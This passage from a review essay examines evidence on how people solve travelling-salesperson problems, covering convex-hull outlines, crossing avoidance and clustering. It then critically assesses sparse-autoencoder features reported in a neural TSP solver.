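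The first of the reply's three new experiments separated the effect of the number of interior points from that of the total number of points. Each 40-point problem had a 20-point version with the same interior points but 20 fewer hull points, and 21 students drew usable tours, each at only one of the two sizes. With 20 points, the average gap was 5.8 per cent for problems with five interior points and 12.2 per cent for those with 15. With 40 points, the gaps were 5.4 and 8.2 per cent. The number of interior points had a significant effect and the total did not, as the hull hypothesis predicts.

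However, a person who only avoided crossings could produce the same pattern. Avoiding crossings fixes the order of the hull points, so any excess length has to come from how the tour includes the interior points. The sample was also small and the scores varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the total.

Thirteen of the 84 tours in this experiment crossed themselves, and these are more informative because they show something about how people drew them. Ten of the 13 still visited the hull points in order. In five of those ten, the person joined all the interior points first, came out to the hull and turned the wrong way. They then followed the hull in order and had to cross a line to return to the start. In 11 of the 13, the crossing came on the last line, but on the 20-point problems it had been unavoidable since about the eighth. People seem to have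 followed the boundary and also put off crossings for as long as they could, although in some cases following the boundary would have delayed the crossing anyway.

The second experiment used nine hull points in a rough circle and one interior point, either at the centre or 13 mm away from it. Each layout has nine tours without crossings, one for each side of the hull that could bend in to meet the interior point. If people cared only about avoiding crossings, they should draw all nine equally often. Of the 53 people whose tours counted for the central layout, 29 drew the same tour. For the off-centre layout, 36 of 52 people drew one of the two shortest. Overall, the extra length of each tour accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in how often people drew it.

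MacGregor and colleagues took this as support for the hull model, which inserts each point where it adds the least length. But with one interior point, the nine tours differ in length only by how much inserting that point adds. The result therefore shows that people prefer shorter tours, which any account of people trying to draw a short tour would predict. It does count against one rival rule, in which people go to the nearest point that doesn't cause a crossing. Nobody following that rule would have drawn the second-shortest tour of the off-centre layout, but 14 people drew it.

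In the third experiment, some of the dots lay along a smooth curve, and anyone who followed it would eventually have to cross a line. Two versions of the layout had the same number of hull points, but in one their positions made the outline easier to see. With the less obvious outline, 24 of 50 people drew a crossing, compared with 13 of 51 with the more obvious one. The experimenters reported that chance would produce such a difference less than one time in a thousand, but a standard chi-squared test on these counts gives about one in fifty.

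Every tour with a crossing in this experiment also broke hull order, so we can't tell from the counts which of the two people were trying to avoid. Still, an aversion to crossings alone doesn't easily explain the difference between the layouts, since a crossing makes the tour longer than it needs to be in both. The difference suggests that people rely on an outline they can see, and rely on it less when it is harder to see. More than a third of the tours crossed themselves, compared with 6 per cent in the earlier experiments, so people often failed to foresee a crossing that was several lines away.

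### Comparing the shapes of tours

*The roles of the convex hull and the number of potential intersections* (Vickers, Lee and colleagues, 2003) reports results that are awkward for both the hull and crossing-avoidance explanations. The experiment varied the number of hull points and the number of potential crossings, meaning pairs of possible lines that would intersect. People did worse with more hull points, although on the hull hypothesis these should add almost no difficulty. They also did worse with fewer potential crossings, which should have helped if the difficulty lay in avoiding crossings. Vickers and colleagues suggested instead that people link clusters of near neighbours.

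Most of the evidence for the hull model was about tour length, and any method that produces short tours will match people fairly well on that. Tak, Plaisier and van Rooij (2008), in *Some Tours are More Equal than Others*, called such tests weak because a false model would probably pass them. For a stricter test, they programmed the model and compared the shapes of its tours with those of people's tours on six sets of points. The shapes differed substantially and systematically on five of the six.

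This counts against the model's particular steps, but people might still use the outline in some other way. One way to find out is to test them on open paths, which don't return to the start. MacGregor, Chronicle and Ormerod (2006), in *A Comparison of Heuristic and Human Performance on Open Versions*, studied how people find a short open path from one side of the dots to the other. In three of four experiments, people did worse on open paths than on closed tours of the same points. We would expect this if people normally use the boundary to guide their tours, but open paths may simply be harder.

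MacGregor and colleagues also adapted the hull idea to open paths. Their rule goes to the closest point it can reach without crossing the hull of the points still to be visited. On twelve problems with 12 points each, they compared its paths with the one that people drew most often. Of the 11 lines in each path, the hull rule matched 8.7 on average, the nearest-neighbour rule 7.5, and a rule designed to avoid crossings 5.3. This last rule visits the points in order from one side of the page to the other, so its low score is weak evidence against subtler ways of avoiding crossings. The nearest-neighbour rule's paths crossed themselves in nine of the twelve problems, whereas only 2 per cent of people's paths did, so people must be using something besides the distance to the next point.

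The most convincing evidence that people use the convex hull comes from indentations, places where a tour leaves the hull to visit one or more interior points before reaching the next hull point. The 1996 experiments found few indentations in people's tours. Van Rooij and colleagues replied that the shortest tours for those problems also had few, so people could have produced few just by drawing short tours. But when van Rooij and other colleagues tested this on random problems in 2006, they found fewer indentations in people's tours than in the shortest ones, contrary to their expectations.

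MacGregor (2012), in *Indentations and Starting Points in Traveling Sales Tour Problems*, then compared tours of almost the same length. He took sets of five hull points and five interior points and moved one central point until two tours with different numbers of indentations were tied for shortest, or nearly tied (within 0.25 per cent). Twenty people solved several such problems. They drew one of these two tours in 60 cases, and in 41 of those they drew the one with fewer indentations. Neither tour crosses itself and their lengths are almost equal, so the choice can't be explained by people avoiding crossings or preferring short tours. It would be explained by people starting with an outline and bending it inwards only where necessary.

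People don't seem to have this preference when they look at finished tours. In a second experiment, MacGregor showed people pairs of optimal tours with different numbers of indentations and asked which was shorter. The number of indentations didn't significantly affect their answers. So the preference probably comes from how people build a tour rather than from a belief that smoother tours are shorter.

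### Crossings as a warning sign

People treat crossings as a sign of a long tour. In his 2017 experiments, MacGregor showed 20 people pairs of finished tours through the same points, one with a crossing and one without. The lengths were within 2 per cent of each other, and the tour with the crossing was nearly always slightly shorter. People still judged it longer 66 per cent of the time, and 15 of the 20 mentioned crossings when he asked what they had looked for. In a follow-up, several crossings had about the same effect as one.

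This shows that people can recognise a crossing and connect it with length, but not that the connection guides their drawing. The result for indentations shows that what people recognise in a tour can differ from what guides their drawing. People are also poor judges of finished tours. Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived optimality of competing solutions to the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem*, asked 120 people to pick the shortest of four tours through the same points. The participants were right 47 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. People therefore probably don't draw good tours by imagining several and keeping the shortest.

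The crossings people do make also follow a pattern. Kyritsis, Gulliver and Feredoes (2018), in *Acknowledging crossing-avoidance heuristic violations when solving the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem*, found that several properties of a problem predict whether a person's tour will cross, including the number of hull points, the total number of points and the average distance between them. The starting point may matter too. MacGregor (2014), in *An Investigation of Starting Point Preferences in Human Performance*, told people whether to begin on the boundary or inside it. This did not affect the length of their tours or the time they took, but there was some sign that starting near the centre led to more crossings. That would fit the mistakes from 2004, in which people worked outwards from the interior and then turned the wrong way at the hull.

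### What kind of boundary people use

On the four levels in the previous section, the evidence about people goes somewhat beyond resemblance. The tied tours and the layouts with more and less obvious outlines both suggest that the outline affects where people draw their lines. There is strong evidence that people notice crossings and think them wasteful. It is still unclear whether people avoid crossings throughout the drawing, or whether following the outline leaves few to avoid until the last steps.

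It is also unclear whether the boundary people use is the convex hull. The strict geometric definition counts a dot just inside the hull as an interior point, but people may not. MacGregor and colleagues kept the interior points in their 2004 experiment well away from the hull, because a point close to it might in effect act as a hull point. In their work on open paths, they suggested giving the hull's edge some thickness, so that any dot touching it would count as a hull point. The rule could then produce some paths that are more typical of people than those it produces with perfect information.

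If they are right, the human concept is closer to "on or near the outside" than to "corner of the smallest enclosing polygon". It would be easy to test this by placing dots just inside the hull and seeing whether people visit them in sequence with the hull points even when a shorter tour would not. Until someone does, a neural network feature that picks out exactly the hull points could be more precise than the human concept, and one that also responds to points just inside the hull could be the closer match.

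## Clusters in human tours

The main alternative to the hull hypothesis is that people see the dots in groups, connect the dots within each group, and connect the groups. Vickers and colleagues suggested this in 2003 to explain results that neither the hull hypothesis nor crossing avoidance could explain. Dry, Preiss and Wagemans trace the idea back to at least a 1974 study by N. I. Polianova in *Clustering, Randomness, and Regularity* (2012).

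Grouping would explain how people plan tours with so little search. Thirty dots have about 4.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> tours. If someone divides them into five groups of six and orders each group separately, there are 720 orders to consider for each group and 12 ways to arrange the groups in a loop, or 3,612 possibilities in all. The result may not be the shortest tour, because the best order within a group depends on where the tour enters and leaves it, and that depends on the other groups.

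### The pyramid model

Graham, Joshi and Pizlo (2000), in *The traveling salesman problem*, tested people on problems of 6 to 30 points and compared them with five standard approximate algorithms. They judged none of the five to be an adequate psychological model, and proposed one based on the way the visual system handles a scene at several levels of detail. It works from coarse to fine:

1. Blur the picture of the dots to several different degrees. Stack the results in layers, with the original at the bottom and the most blurred version at the top.
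2. Find the peaks of brightness in each layer. Blurring merges dots that are close together, so one peak can represent a whole group. Higher layers have fewer peaks, and the top layer has three.
3. Join the three peaks at the top. Three points have only one tour.
4. Go down one layer. Starting with the brightest peak, insert each one into the tour where it adds the least length.
5. Repeat step 4 until the tour runs through the dots themselves.

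Graham and colleagues found that their model performed much like people. Its step 4 uses the same insertion cost as the hull model, so the two models differ mainly in their starting sketch, which is the outer boundary in the hull model and three blurred groups in Graham's. Step 4 puts each dot where it adds the least length to the tour, even if that separates it from the rest of its group.

The model needs the whole picture at every level of detail throughout, although people see sharply only near the point they are looking at. *Traveling Salesman Problem* (Pizlo, Stefanov and colleagues, 2006) revises the model to allow for this. The revised model blurs the picture and cuts it in two along the vertical or horizontal line that best avoids bright areas. It then cuts each part again, with less blur each time, until every dot is alone. The first tour is a loop between the two largest groups.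 The model works out the details only around the current dot, and breaks up the groups ahead as it approaches them. Because it cuts only vertically and horizontally, rotating the picture can change the groups. Pizlo and colleagues also warn that it may do badly on long slanting strings of dots. They fitted it to five people, three of whom were authors.

### The k-means model

Kong and Schunn (2007), in *Global vs. local information processing in visual/spatial problem solving*, doubted that people could remember either a pyramid of sketches or a hull outline that changes with every insertion. They wanted a sketch that was simple enough to remember and still useful for placing every dot. Their model has three steps:

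1. Divide the n dots into K = 2√n clusters using k-means, a standard algorithm.
2. Find a short tour of the cluster centres and draw a smooth closed curve through them in that order. If there are six or more centres, the model applies itself to the centres first. With fewer, it checks every tour.
3. Find the place on the curve nearest to each dot, and join the dots in the order in which these places occur along the curve.

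The k-means algorithm looks for the clusters that minimise

$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in S_j} |x_i - \mu_j|^2,$$

where S<sub>j</sub> is the set of dots in cluster j, x<sub>i</sub> is the position of dot i and μ<sub>j</sub> is the cluster's centre. It starts with provisional centres, assigns each dot to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its dots, and repeats until nothing changes. The result can depend on the starting centres, so Kong and Schunn ran the model 40 times on each problem.

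The clusters are small, with two or three points each in a 25-point problem (ten clusters) and five each in a 100-point problem (twenty clusters). The model discards them once it has drawn the curve, so, like the pyramid model, it doesn't have to finish one cluster before starting the next.

Kong and Schunn also tested 28 graduate students on 20 problems of 10 to 100 dots. Ten students could see all the dots throughout, and their tours were 5 per cent too long on average. Nine others saw all the dots at first and could make notes. They then chose an order for larger dots that marked the cluster centres. After that, they joined the original dots one cluster at a time, with the rest hidden. Their tours were 11 per cent too long on average. The last nine also worked on one cluster at a time but never saw the whole layout, and their tours were 16 per cent too long on average.

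Seeing the whole layout therefore helps, even when people have to remember it. But the experiment doesn't show that people remember the layout as clusters, because a preview also shows them the outline. The preview group also chose the order of the clusters, while the last group did not, so that choice may explain part of the preview group's advantage.

To compare models, Kong and Schunn counted how many people with a full view joined each pair of dots, and correlated these counts with how often each model joined the same pair.

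| | Correlation with people's links | Crossings, summed over 20 problems | Difference from people's average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 2.3 | – |
| k-means model | 0.89 | 2.8 | +4 |
| Hull model of 2000 | 0.87 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour rule | 0.83 | 110 | +17 |
| Insertion into the hull, in any order | 0.78 | 6 | −1 |
| Pyramid model | 0.77 | 14 | +2 |

These results don't favour clusters over the outline. The k-means model scores highest on links, but only by a small margin. The nearest-neighbour rule scores 0.83 even though its tours are far too long and full of crossings, which means that much of the correlation must come from short links that almost any method would draw. The pyramid model and the simple insertion method produce only one tour per problem, which puts them at a disadvantage when compared with a group of people who draw different tours.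 On a 100-point problem, the k-means model zigzagged along the outer edge, while people and the hull model followed it smoothly.

### Do tours follow the groups people see?

A model's clusters may differ from the ones people see, so Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues (2022), in *Use of clustering in human solutions of the traveling salesperson problem*, asked 67 students to circle the clusters they saw in 40 layouts of 10 to 30 dots. After five minutes of arithmetic, the students drew tours of the same layouts in a new order, with half of the layouts turned upside down. The dots in half of the layouts were closer together than in a typical random layout ("clustered"), and in the other half they were farther apart ("dispersed"). The difference was subtle enough that the clustered layouts did not look obviously clustered when seen alone.

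Marupudi and colleagues measured how far each tour departed from the same student's clusters with a deviance score,

$$\frac{t-c}{n-c},$$

where n is the number of dots, c the number of clusters and t the number of times the tour passes from one cluster to another, including the return to the start. A tour that finishes each cluster before leaving it has t = c and a score of 0. A tour that changes cluster at every step has t = n and a score of 1.

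The shortest tour doesn't always follow the clusters. For example, suppose three pairs of dots lie in a row, 10 cm apart, and the dots in each pair are 1 cm apart, one above the other. Most people would presumably circle the three pairs, so n = 6 and c = 3. The shortest tour runs along the three lower dots and back along the three upper ones, and is 42 cm long. It passes through the middle pair twice, so t = 4 and the score is (4 − 3)/(6 − 3), or one third. The best tour that finishes each pair before leaving it scores 0, but it is 43 cm long and crosses itself.

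The students' tours usually agreed with the clusters perfectly or nearly so. The score was exactly 0, meaning perfect agreement, on 52 per cent of all trials and 43 per cent of those with dispersed layouts, which implies about 60 per cent for clustered layouts. Perfect agreement became much rarer on dispersed layouts as the number of dots rose from 10 to 15, but mostly stayed above 50 per cent on clustered layouts of every size.

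Every student circled clusters before drawing any tours. The arithmetic and the turned layouts would have made it harder to remember particular clusters, but 40 rounds of circling could still have put the students in the habit of looking for groups. Having half the students draw tours first would have shown whether the circling affected their tours.

Timing gave some further evidence. Links between clusters are longer than links within them, so they take longer to make. To account for this, Marupudi and colleagues estimated each student's movement times using Fitts' law, which relates the time of a movement to its distance and the size of its target, and subtracted them. Links between clusters still took over 50 milliseconds longer. This fits the idea that people pause to choose the next cluster. But people might hesitate there even if they never thought in terms of clusters, because the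 next dot within a cluster is often obvious, whereas someone leaving a cluster may have several distant dots to choose from.

### Short tours follow clusters anyway

The 52 per cent agreement is not due to chance, because random tours almost never agreed perfectly with the students' clusters. But random tours are a weak baseline, since people don't draw tours at random.

Marupudi and colleagues also compared the students' clusters with the shortest tours, which they computed with Concorde. The program has no step that groups dots as people do. Concorde's tours agreed with the clusters about as well as the students' own tours did on clustered layouts, and better than the students' tours did on dispersed layouts.

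This greatly weakens the inference from agreement to use. Agreement is evidence that people use clusters only to the extent that the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{people use their clusters})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{people find short tours in another way})}$$

is greater than 1. Concorde finds short tours in another way, and its tours agree with the clusters at least as well as people's do, so the ratio may be close to 1. Dots in a cluster are near one another, and a short tour tends to join near dots. A network trained to produce short tours would also tend to finish one cluster before the next, whether or not any feature inside it represented clusters.

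The comparison is not quite fair, because people's tours are longer than the shortest ones. A better baseline would be tours that are about as long as people's but produced by a method that ignores clusters. If these agreed with the clusters less than people's tours did, that would be evidence that people use clusters.

Marupudi and colleagues suggest that people may regroup the remaining dots each time they finish a cluster, which would explain the pauses and the poorer agreement on dispersed layouts. People may also use other strategies when there are few clear clusters. Both suggestions are plausible, but they make the hypothesis harder to test, because a tour that doesn't follow the clusters someone circled earlier no longer counts against it. A simpler explanation is that people try to draw short tours and sometimes fail, and their mistakes often break up clusters.

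In a third comparison, the experimenters ran k-means on each layout, setting it to find as many clusters as the student had circled. The students' tours matched these clusters less well than the ones they had circled. This counts against k-means as a literal account of how people group dots. It doesn't show that a student's own clusters shaped that student's tour, because people in general may see groups that suit short tours better than k-means clusters do. Comparing each tour with the clusters another student circled on the same layout would help test this. If tours matched students' own clusters better than other students' clusters, the tendency of short tours to follow clusters wouldn't explain the difference.

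### Why clustered layouts are easier

If people use clusters, they should do better when the clusters are easy to see. In their 2012 experiment, Dry, Preiss and Wagemans varied how clustered the dots were, using the ratio

$$R = \frac{\bar r}{\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{A/n}},$$

where r̄ is the average distance from a dot to its nearest neighbour and A is the area. The denominator is the average to expect from randomly scattered dots, so R is 1 for a random layout, less for a clustered one and more for a regular one. The largest possible value is about 2.15, for a triangular lattice. Twenty-five people drew tours of fifteen 49-point layouts, five each at R = 0.62, 1.00 and 1.38. The three kinds of layout had almost the same number of hull points and of potential crossings.

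People's tours were closest to optimal on the clustered layouts and furthest from it on the regular ones. Several people remarked afterwards that problems were easier when the dots were "bunched". But clustering may also make problems easier for methods that ignore clusters, and Dry and colleagues did not check this by running the rival models on their layouts. They had also expected clustering to save time by reducing a problem with many dots to one with a few clusters, but the times people took did not differ significantly.

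Patterns other than clusters also help people find short tours. Dry and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which people's tours of a perfect 6 × 8 grid of dots were only 1.7 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour, compared with about 10 per cent for 48 random dots. A grid has no clusters, but it has an obvious pattern and a great many equally short tours.

MacGregor (2013), in *Effects of Cluster Location on Human Performance on the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, raised another objection, that the layouts used in 2012 may have differed in where their clusters were as well as in how clustered they were. He placed the same cluster either near the boundary or closer to the centre, and people solved the problems faster and better when it was near the boundary, so it is unclear how much of the earlier effect came from clustering. The effect of location would make sense if people started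 from an outline, because they would meet a cluster near the boundary on their way round but would have to decide when to turn inwards for a central one.

People group dots and draw tours more consistently when the layout is clustered. In *Clustering as a precursor to efficient and near-optimal solution* (2020), 42 people grouped the dots in 56 layouts on two occasions. The average similarity between a person's two groupings was 0.75, where 1 means identical, and it was higher for layouts with more cluster structure. In *The role of clustering in the efficient solution* (2021), Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues asked 46 students to draw tours of 32 layouts twice. A student's two tours of a layout shared 77 per cent of their links on average, and the overlap was 11 percentage points higher for clustered layouts. Adding dots made tours less consistent only on dispersed layouts.

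Circling and drawing tours show a similar pattern, as expected if one depends on the other. But a clustered layout may also have fewer tours that are nearly as short as the best one, so anyone looking for a short tour would tend to find the same one twice. As in 2012, clustering made tours shorter relative to the optimum but did not make people faster, although Marupudi and colleagues had expected faster tours.

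The 2021 and 2022 papers also contain an unresolved error. Their printed formula gives positive scores to layouts whose dots are unusually far apart, but their text uses positive scores for clustered layouts. The error is probably in the formula, because people did better on the layouts labelled clustered, as they did in 2012. If the labels were wrong instead, the differences between clustered and dispersed layouts would be reversed, but the overall 52 per cent would not change.

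Sashank Varma, a co-author of both papers, presented the combined case in a 2025 talk, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem*. He proposed that people use a divide-and-conquer strategy in which they group the dots by eye, solve each cluster as a small TSP and join the solutions. He cited evidence that people draw similar tours on different occasions and that 52 per cent of tours follow the clusters perfectly. The 52 per cent figure is the same as in 2022 and appears to come from the same experiment, not a replication.

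### What people say, and what they do on foot

Under Varma's proposal, everyone uses the same method. In *The verbalization of multiple strategies*, Tenbrink and Wiener (2008) asked people afterwards how they had planned their routes and found a range of methods. Both the descriptions and the routes themselves pointed to strategies related to those psychologists have proposed for the TSP. People combined these strategies flexibly and simplified different parts of the task in different ways. The task may have encouraged more variety than joining identical dots would, because it included distractors and information about the features of the places. Still, the result suggests that the average of a group should not be treated as one person's method. If some people follow the outline and others look for clusters, a model of either kind will fit the group moderately well.

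People might also rely on the overall layout only when they can see all of it from above. In *A comparison of human performance in figural and navigational versions*, Blaser and Wilber (2013) gave people the same task on paper and in a room where they walked the route. They used nine layouts designed to examine the nearest-neighbour rule, clustering and the hull. People did about equally well in both versions. They did worse when there were more interior points, and better when the nearest-neighbour rule gave the shortest route.

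Blaser and Wilber found no evidence that people preferred global strategies on paper and local ones on foot. If anything, people relied on the nearest-neighbour rule more on paper, where they could see the whole layout. The number of interior points also affected them, so they didn't ignore the overall layout. But evidently people often just go to the nearest dot even when they can see clusters or an outline.

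### Which accounts the data can separate

The nearest-neighbour rule can't fully explain human tours, because it produces far more crossings than people do. The strictest cluster account says that people decide on clusters at the start and finish each one before leaving it. Nearly half of the tours in the 2022 experiment don't fit this account, but that is weak evidence against it. People group the same dots somewhat differently on different occasions, so even someone who followed the account perfectly would sometimes depart from the clusters they had circled earlier. The tours that do fit are also weak evidence for the account, because someone who ignored clusters but drew short tours would often finish each cluster before leaving it anyway.

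Present data also cannot distinguish the looser cluster models from the hull model, and the two may be compatible. *A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem* (Best, 2005) combines rapid visual grouping with a local, step-by-step search. In an earlier version that Kong and Schunn describe, the model finds clusters, plans a route among them with a hull rule, and then picks each dot by looking at up to six points ahead. A person who worked like this would use both concepts, the hull to order the clusters and the clusters to choose most of the links.

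The evidence that people can see clusters is strong, but the evidence that clusters guide their drawing is weaker than the evidence that the outline does. In MacGregor's problems with two tours of equal length, people preferred the one with fewer indentations, so tour length couldn't explain their preference. A similar test for clusters would need layouts with two tours that are almost equal in length, have the same number of indentations and don't cross themselves. One tour would finish every cluster before moving on, and the other would leave a cluster and return to it later. If people drew the first more often, the reason couldn't be tour length, crossings or a preference for fewer indentations.

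## Boundary, cluster and separator features in a trained solver

Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for features in the embeddings of a trained solver. They named three kinds of feature (boundary, cluster and separator) and described the boundary features as active on hull points. The first two names match concepts that psychologists have proposed people use. But the plots supporting the names mainly show where points lie in the square, which doesn't establish whether they lie on the hull or in a cluster.

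### The solver and the sparse autoencoder

The solver follows the design of AM and learned from tour length alone. Its training problems had 100 points placed uniformly at random in a unit square, and its tours came within about 1 per cent of the shortest. The project's web page, *Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, lists five encoder layers and 256-dimensional embeddings, compared with three layers and 128 dimensions in the original AM.

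Narad and colleagues took the embeddings from the end of the encoder. The encoder runs before the tour begins, so these features can represent the layout but not how far the tour has got.

The SAE processes one embedding at a time. Let **x** be the embedding, written as a row of 256 numbers. The SAE first computes a provisional value for every feature:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{x}W_{\text{enc}}^{\top} + \mathbf{b}.$$

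Each row of W<sub>enc</sub> is the direction of one feature, so a feature's value is high when the embedding extends far in that direction. The SAE then keeps the k highest values, sets the others to zero, and uses what is left to rebuild the embedding:

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{sparse}} = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathbf{z}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{z}_{\text{sparse}}W_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

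Training adjusts the matrices and constants to bring the rebuilt embedding close to the original, with a penalty that discourages large feature values. The paper also writes the middle step as ReLU(z − τ), where τ is the k-th highest value and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Taken literally, this formula would lower every surviving value by τ and set the k-th one to zero, which doesn't match the description in the text. The difference would affect how bright points look in the plots but would hardly change which points are active.

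The SAE has 1,024 features, four times the number of dimensions in the embedding, and keeps only the highest tenth, about 102, active at each point. An average feature is therefore active at about ten of a problem's 100 points. A feature's value is zero wherever about 102 others have higher values, even if its direction is present in the embedding.

To train the SAE, Narad and colleagues ran the solver on 100,000 problems of the kind it had learned from, which gave them ten million point embeddings. They tried 24 settings, combining three SAE sizes, two proportions of active features and four penalty strengths. They chose among these by how accurately the SAE rebuilt the embeddings and how interpretable its features looked, and they acknowledge that the choice needs a more systematic evaluation. The chosen SAE rebuilt the embeddings almost perfectly. Its interpretable-looking features are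 less surprising because they selected partly for such features, and they don't report what the other 23 SAEs contained.

### How the features got their names

Narad and colleagues plotted ten new problems on top of one another in a single square to see what a feature responded to. They coloured each of the 1,000 points by the feature's value there and used the marker's shape to show which problem the point came from. They then looked for patterns and named them. They do not report how many of the 1,024 features fit each name, or any measure of how closely a feature follows the hull or the density of points.

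The paper and the web page describe what seem to be the same kinds of feature in noticeably different words:

| Description in the paper | Label on the web page | A simpler reading |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary: active on hull points | "I'm on the edge" | Near the edge of the square |
| Cluster: active in locally dense regions | "Focus on one spot" | In one particular part of the square |
| Separator: encodes partitions of the points | "Linear separator" | On one side of a fixed line |
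| – | "Unclear / Mysterious" | – |

The labels on the web page are closer to what the plots show. The abstract in the conference listing for *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* refers only to "boundary detection", not to the hull. On the web page, the hull appears before any results, in an example of a feature that would help explain the solver's choices if researchers could reliably name it.

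Plotting ten unrelated layouts together shows where each point lies in the square but makes it hard to see how the point relates to others in its own problem. A feature that depends on position will show a clean pattern, but one that depends on a relation between points will do so only if that relation tends to go with position. For example, a feature for points with a very close neighbour would appear as bright specks scattered across the square, and a viewer might well label it "Unclear / Mysterious". The method is therefore much better at finding features for position than for the concepts in the paper's descriptions.

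### Hull point or edge of the square

Some rough numbers, which are an illustration and not results from the study, show how hard it is to tell a hull feature from a feature for the edge of the square. MathWorld, an online reference work, gives a formula from Rényi and Sulanke's work in the 1960s for the average number of hull points, h, among n points scattered evenly over a square. For large n it is approximately

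$$\mathbb{E}[h] \approx \tfrac{8}{3}\ln n - 0.309.$$

For 100 points this gives 11.97, so each problem has about 12 hull points. The strip within 0.05 of the square's edge has an area of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so it contains about 19 points. About ten of the 12 hull points lie in this strip.

In a plot of ten problems, a perfect hull feature would be active at about 120 of the 1,000 points, and a feature for being within 0.05 of the edge would be active at about 190. Both would look like a bright frame around a dark square. The hull feature's plot would have about 90 dark points in the frame and about 20 bright points farther in, but someone expecting to see a boundary could easily overlook them.

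The two features also differ in the shape of the frame. A point near a corner, 0.05 from each of two sides, is on the hull about 73 per cent of the time, because a short line across the corner is likely to separate it from all the other points. A point 0.05 from the middle of one side is on the hull only about 3 per cent of the time. If the feature follows the hull, the frame should therefore be thick at the corners and thin along the sides. But a network could also learn a position feature with the same shape, so the shape alone wouldn't show which feature the network has learned.

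High accuracy alone would not show that a boundary feature represents the hull. A rule that labels every point as interior is right 88 per cent of the time, and one that uses only the distances to the two nearest sides can reach roughly 93 per cent. The feature's accuracy would be evidence only if it were clearly higher than that.

The training problems also did little to make the solver distinguish the two, because every problem filled the same square. A feature for the edge of the square also wouldn't match the looser boundary that people may use, which is the outside of the dots, wherever they are on the page.

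### Dense region or one spot

A similar calculation for clusters favours the simpler reading. A circular spot of radius 0.1, away from the edges, contains about three points in each problem, and so about 31 in a plot of ten problems. If a point counts as being in a dense region when at least six others lie within 0.1 of it, about twice the average, then about 9 per cent of points away from the edges qualify.

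A feature for dense regions would then be active at about three of the 31 points in the spot and at more than fifty others scattered around the square. A feature for the spot itself, which is what "Focus on one spot" describes, would be active at all 31 points and nowhere else.

The way the web page displays features could still make a feature that responds to a spot look like one that responds to clusters. Plotting ten problems together puts 31 bright dots in a small patch, although each problem has only about three there. The page also shows the problems where a feature has the highest average value over the 100 points. For a spot feature, these will be problems that happen to have many points in the spot. About one problem in seventy has eight or more there, so the top examples would contain a real cluster even if the feature responded only to position.

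One might also expect a sparse autoencoder to represent position as spots. *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder* (2024) reports that units in a sparse autoencoder trained on images divided the space of images into patches with little overlap. Many of these units responded to particular places, much like place cells in the hippocampus, which are active when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Without the sparsity constraint, the patches overlapped much more.

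Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found something similar in a language model. They trained five types of SAE, including top-k, and looked at how each represented continuous quantities such as the year. The SAEs split these quantities among many features with limited, often overlapping ranges. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that such features make sense only as a group, and that reading them one at a time can suggest a meaning that isn't there. If the route solver's embeddings contain each point's position, an SAE could similarly split position among features that each cover a patch of the map.

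This doesn't rule out a representation of clusters. An SAE could also split a cluster concept by region, so that one feature meant "in a dense group near the top left" and another "in a dense group near the bottom right". Each would look like a spot in the plots, but within the spot the feature's value would rise with the number of close neighbours. The plots don't show whether it does.

### Separators and the coordinates

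The separator features have no obvious counterpart among the concepts proposed for people. The closest is in Pizlo and colleagues' revised pyramid model, which cuts the picture along lines that avoid dense areas. Where those cuts fall depends on the layout, so they would differ across ten unrelated problems. A clean line in a plot of ten problems must stay in roughly the same place in all of them, so it is a poor way to divide the points of any particular problem into sensible groups.

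A network could produce such a feature without having learned anything about tours. AM's first step is a linear formula that turns the coordinates (x, y) into an embedding, so any feature of that embedding has the form

$$px + qy + c,$$

where p, q and c are constants. Setting low values to zero then makes the feature active on one side of a straight line and inactive on the other. Later layers add to the embedding without replacing it, so this information can survive to the end of the encoder. They can also bend the flat sheet of embeddings into a curved surface, and a threshold can then cut off a patch of it, just as a flat cut through a ball removes a cap. In principle, then, the edges, the spots and the separators could all come from the two numbers that the solver received for each point.

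An obvious control is to train the same SAE on a solver with random weights. If the same three kinds of feature appeared there, they couldn't be evidence of what the trained solver had learned about routes. The 2025 study didn't include this control, but the same team used one in its next study.

### What training adds to the embeddings

Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026), in *Probing Neural TSP Representations for Prescriptive Decision Support*, asked whether the embeddings of a similar solver help to answer two other questions about a problem. The first was which point, if removed, would shorten the shortest tour most, and the second was which line in that tour, if it could not be used, would lengthen the tour most. To find the right answers to the first question, they had Concorde solve each 100-point problem once with every point and then 100 more times, leaving out a different point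 each time. They trained probes on embeddings from the trained solver. For comparison, they trained other probes on embeddings from the same network with random weights, and gave another model only geometric information about the problem.

| Share of problems in which the top choice was right | Point to remove | Line to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, random weights | 15.8% | 13.0% |
| Linear probe, trained solver | 41.3% | 41.0% |
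| More powerful probe, random weights | 50.3% | 22.0% |
| More powerful probe, trained solver | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Similar model, geometry only | 57.7% | 14.0% |

Guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time on either question. Training clearly made useful information easier to read with a linear probe. The value of removing a point depends on where the others are, so the trained embeddings contain information about relations between points, not only about each point's own position. The plots from the earlier study are poorly suited to revealing these relations.

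But the results don't indicate hulls or clusters in particular. Choosing the point farthest from its nearest neighbour correctly identified the point to remove 44 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the linear probe did. The more powerful probe did only 3.8 percentage points better on the trained embeddings than the similar model did on geometry alone, and that difference could easily be chance with 250 test problems. The gap between trained and random weights is much larger for the line to keep, but that test used only 100 problems.

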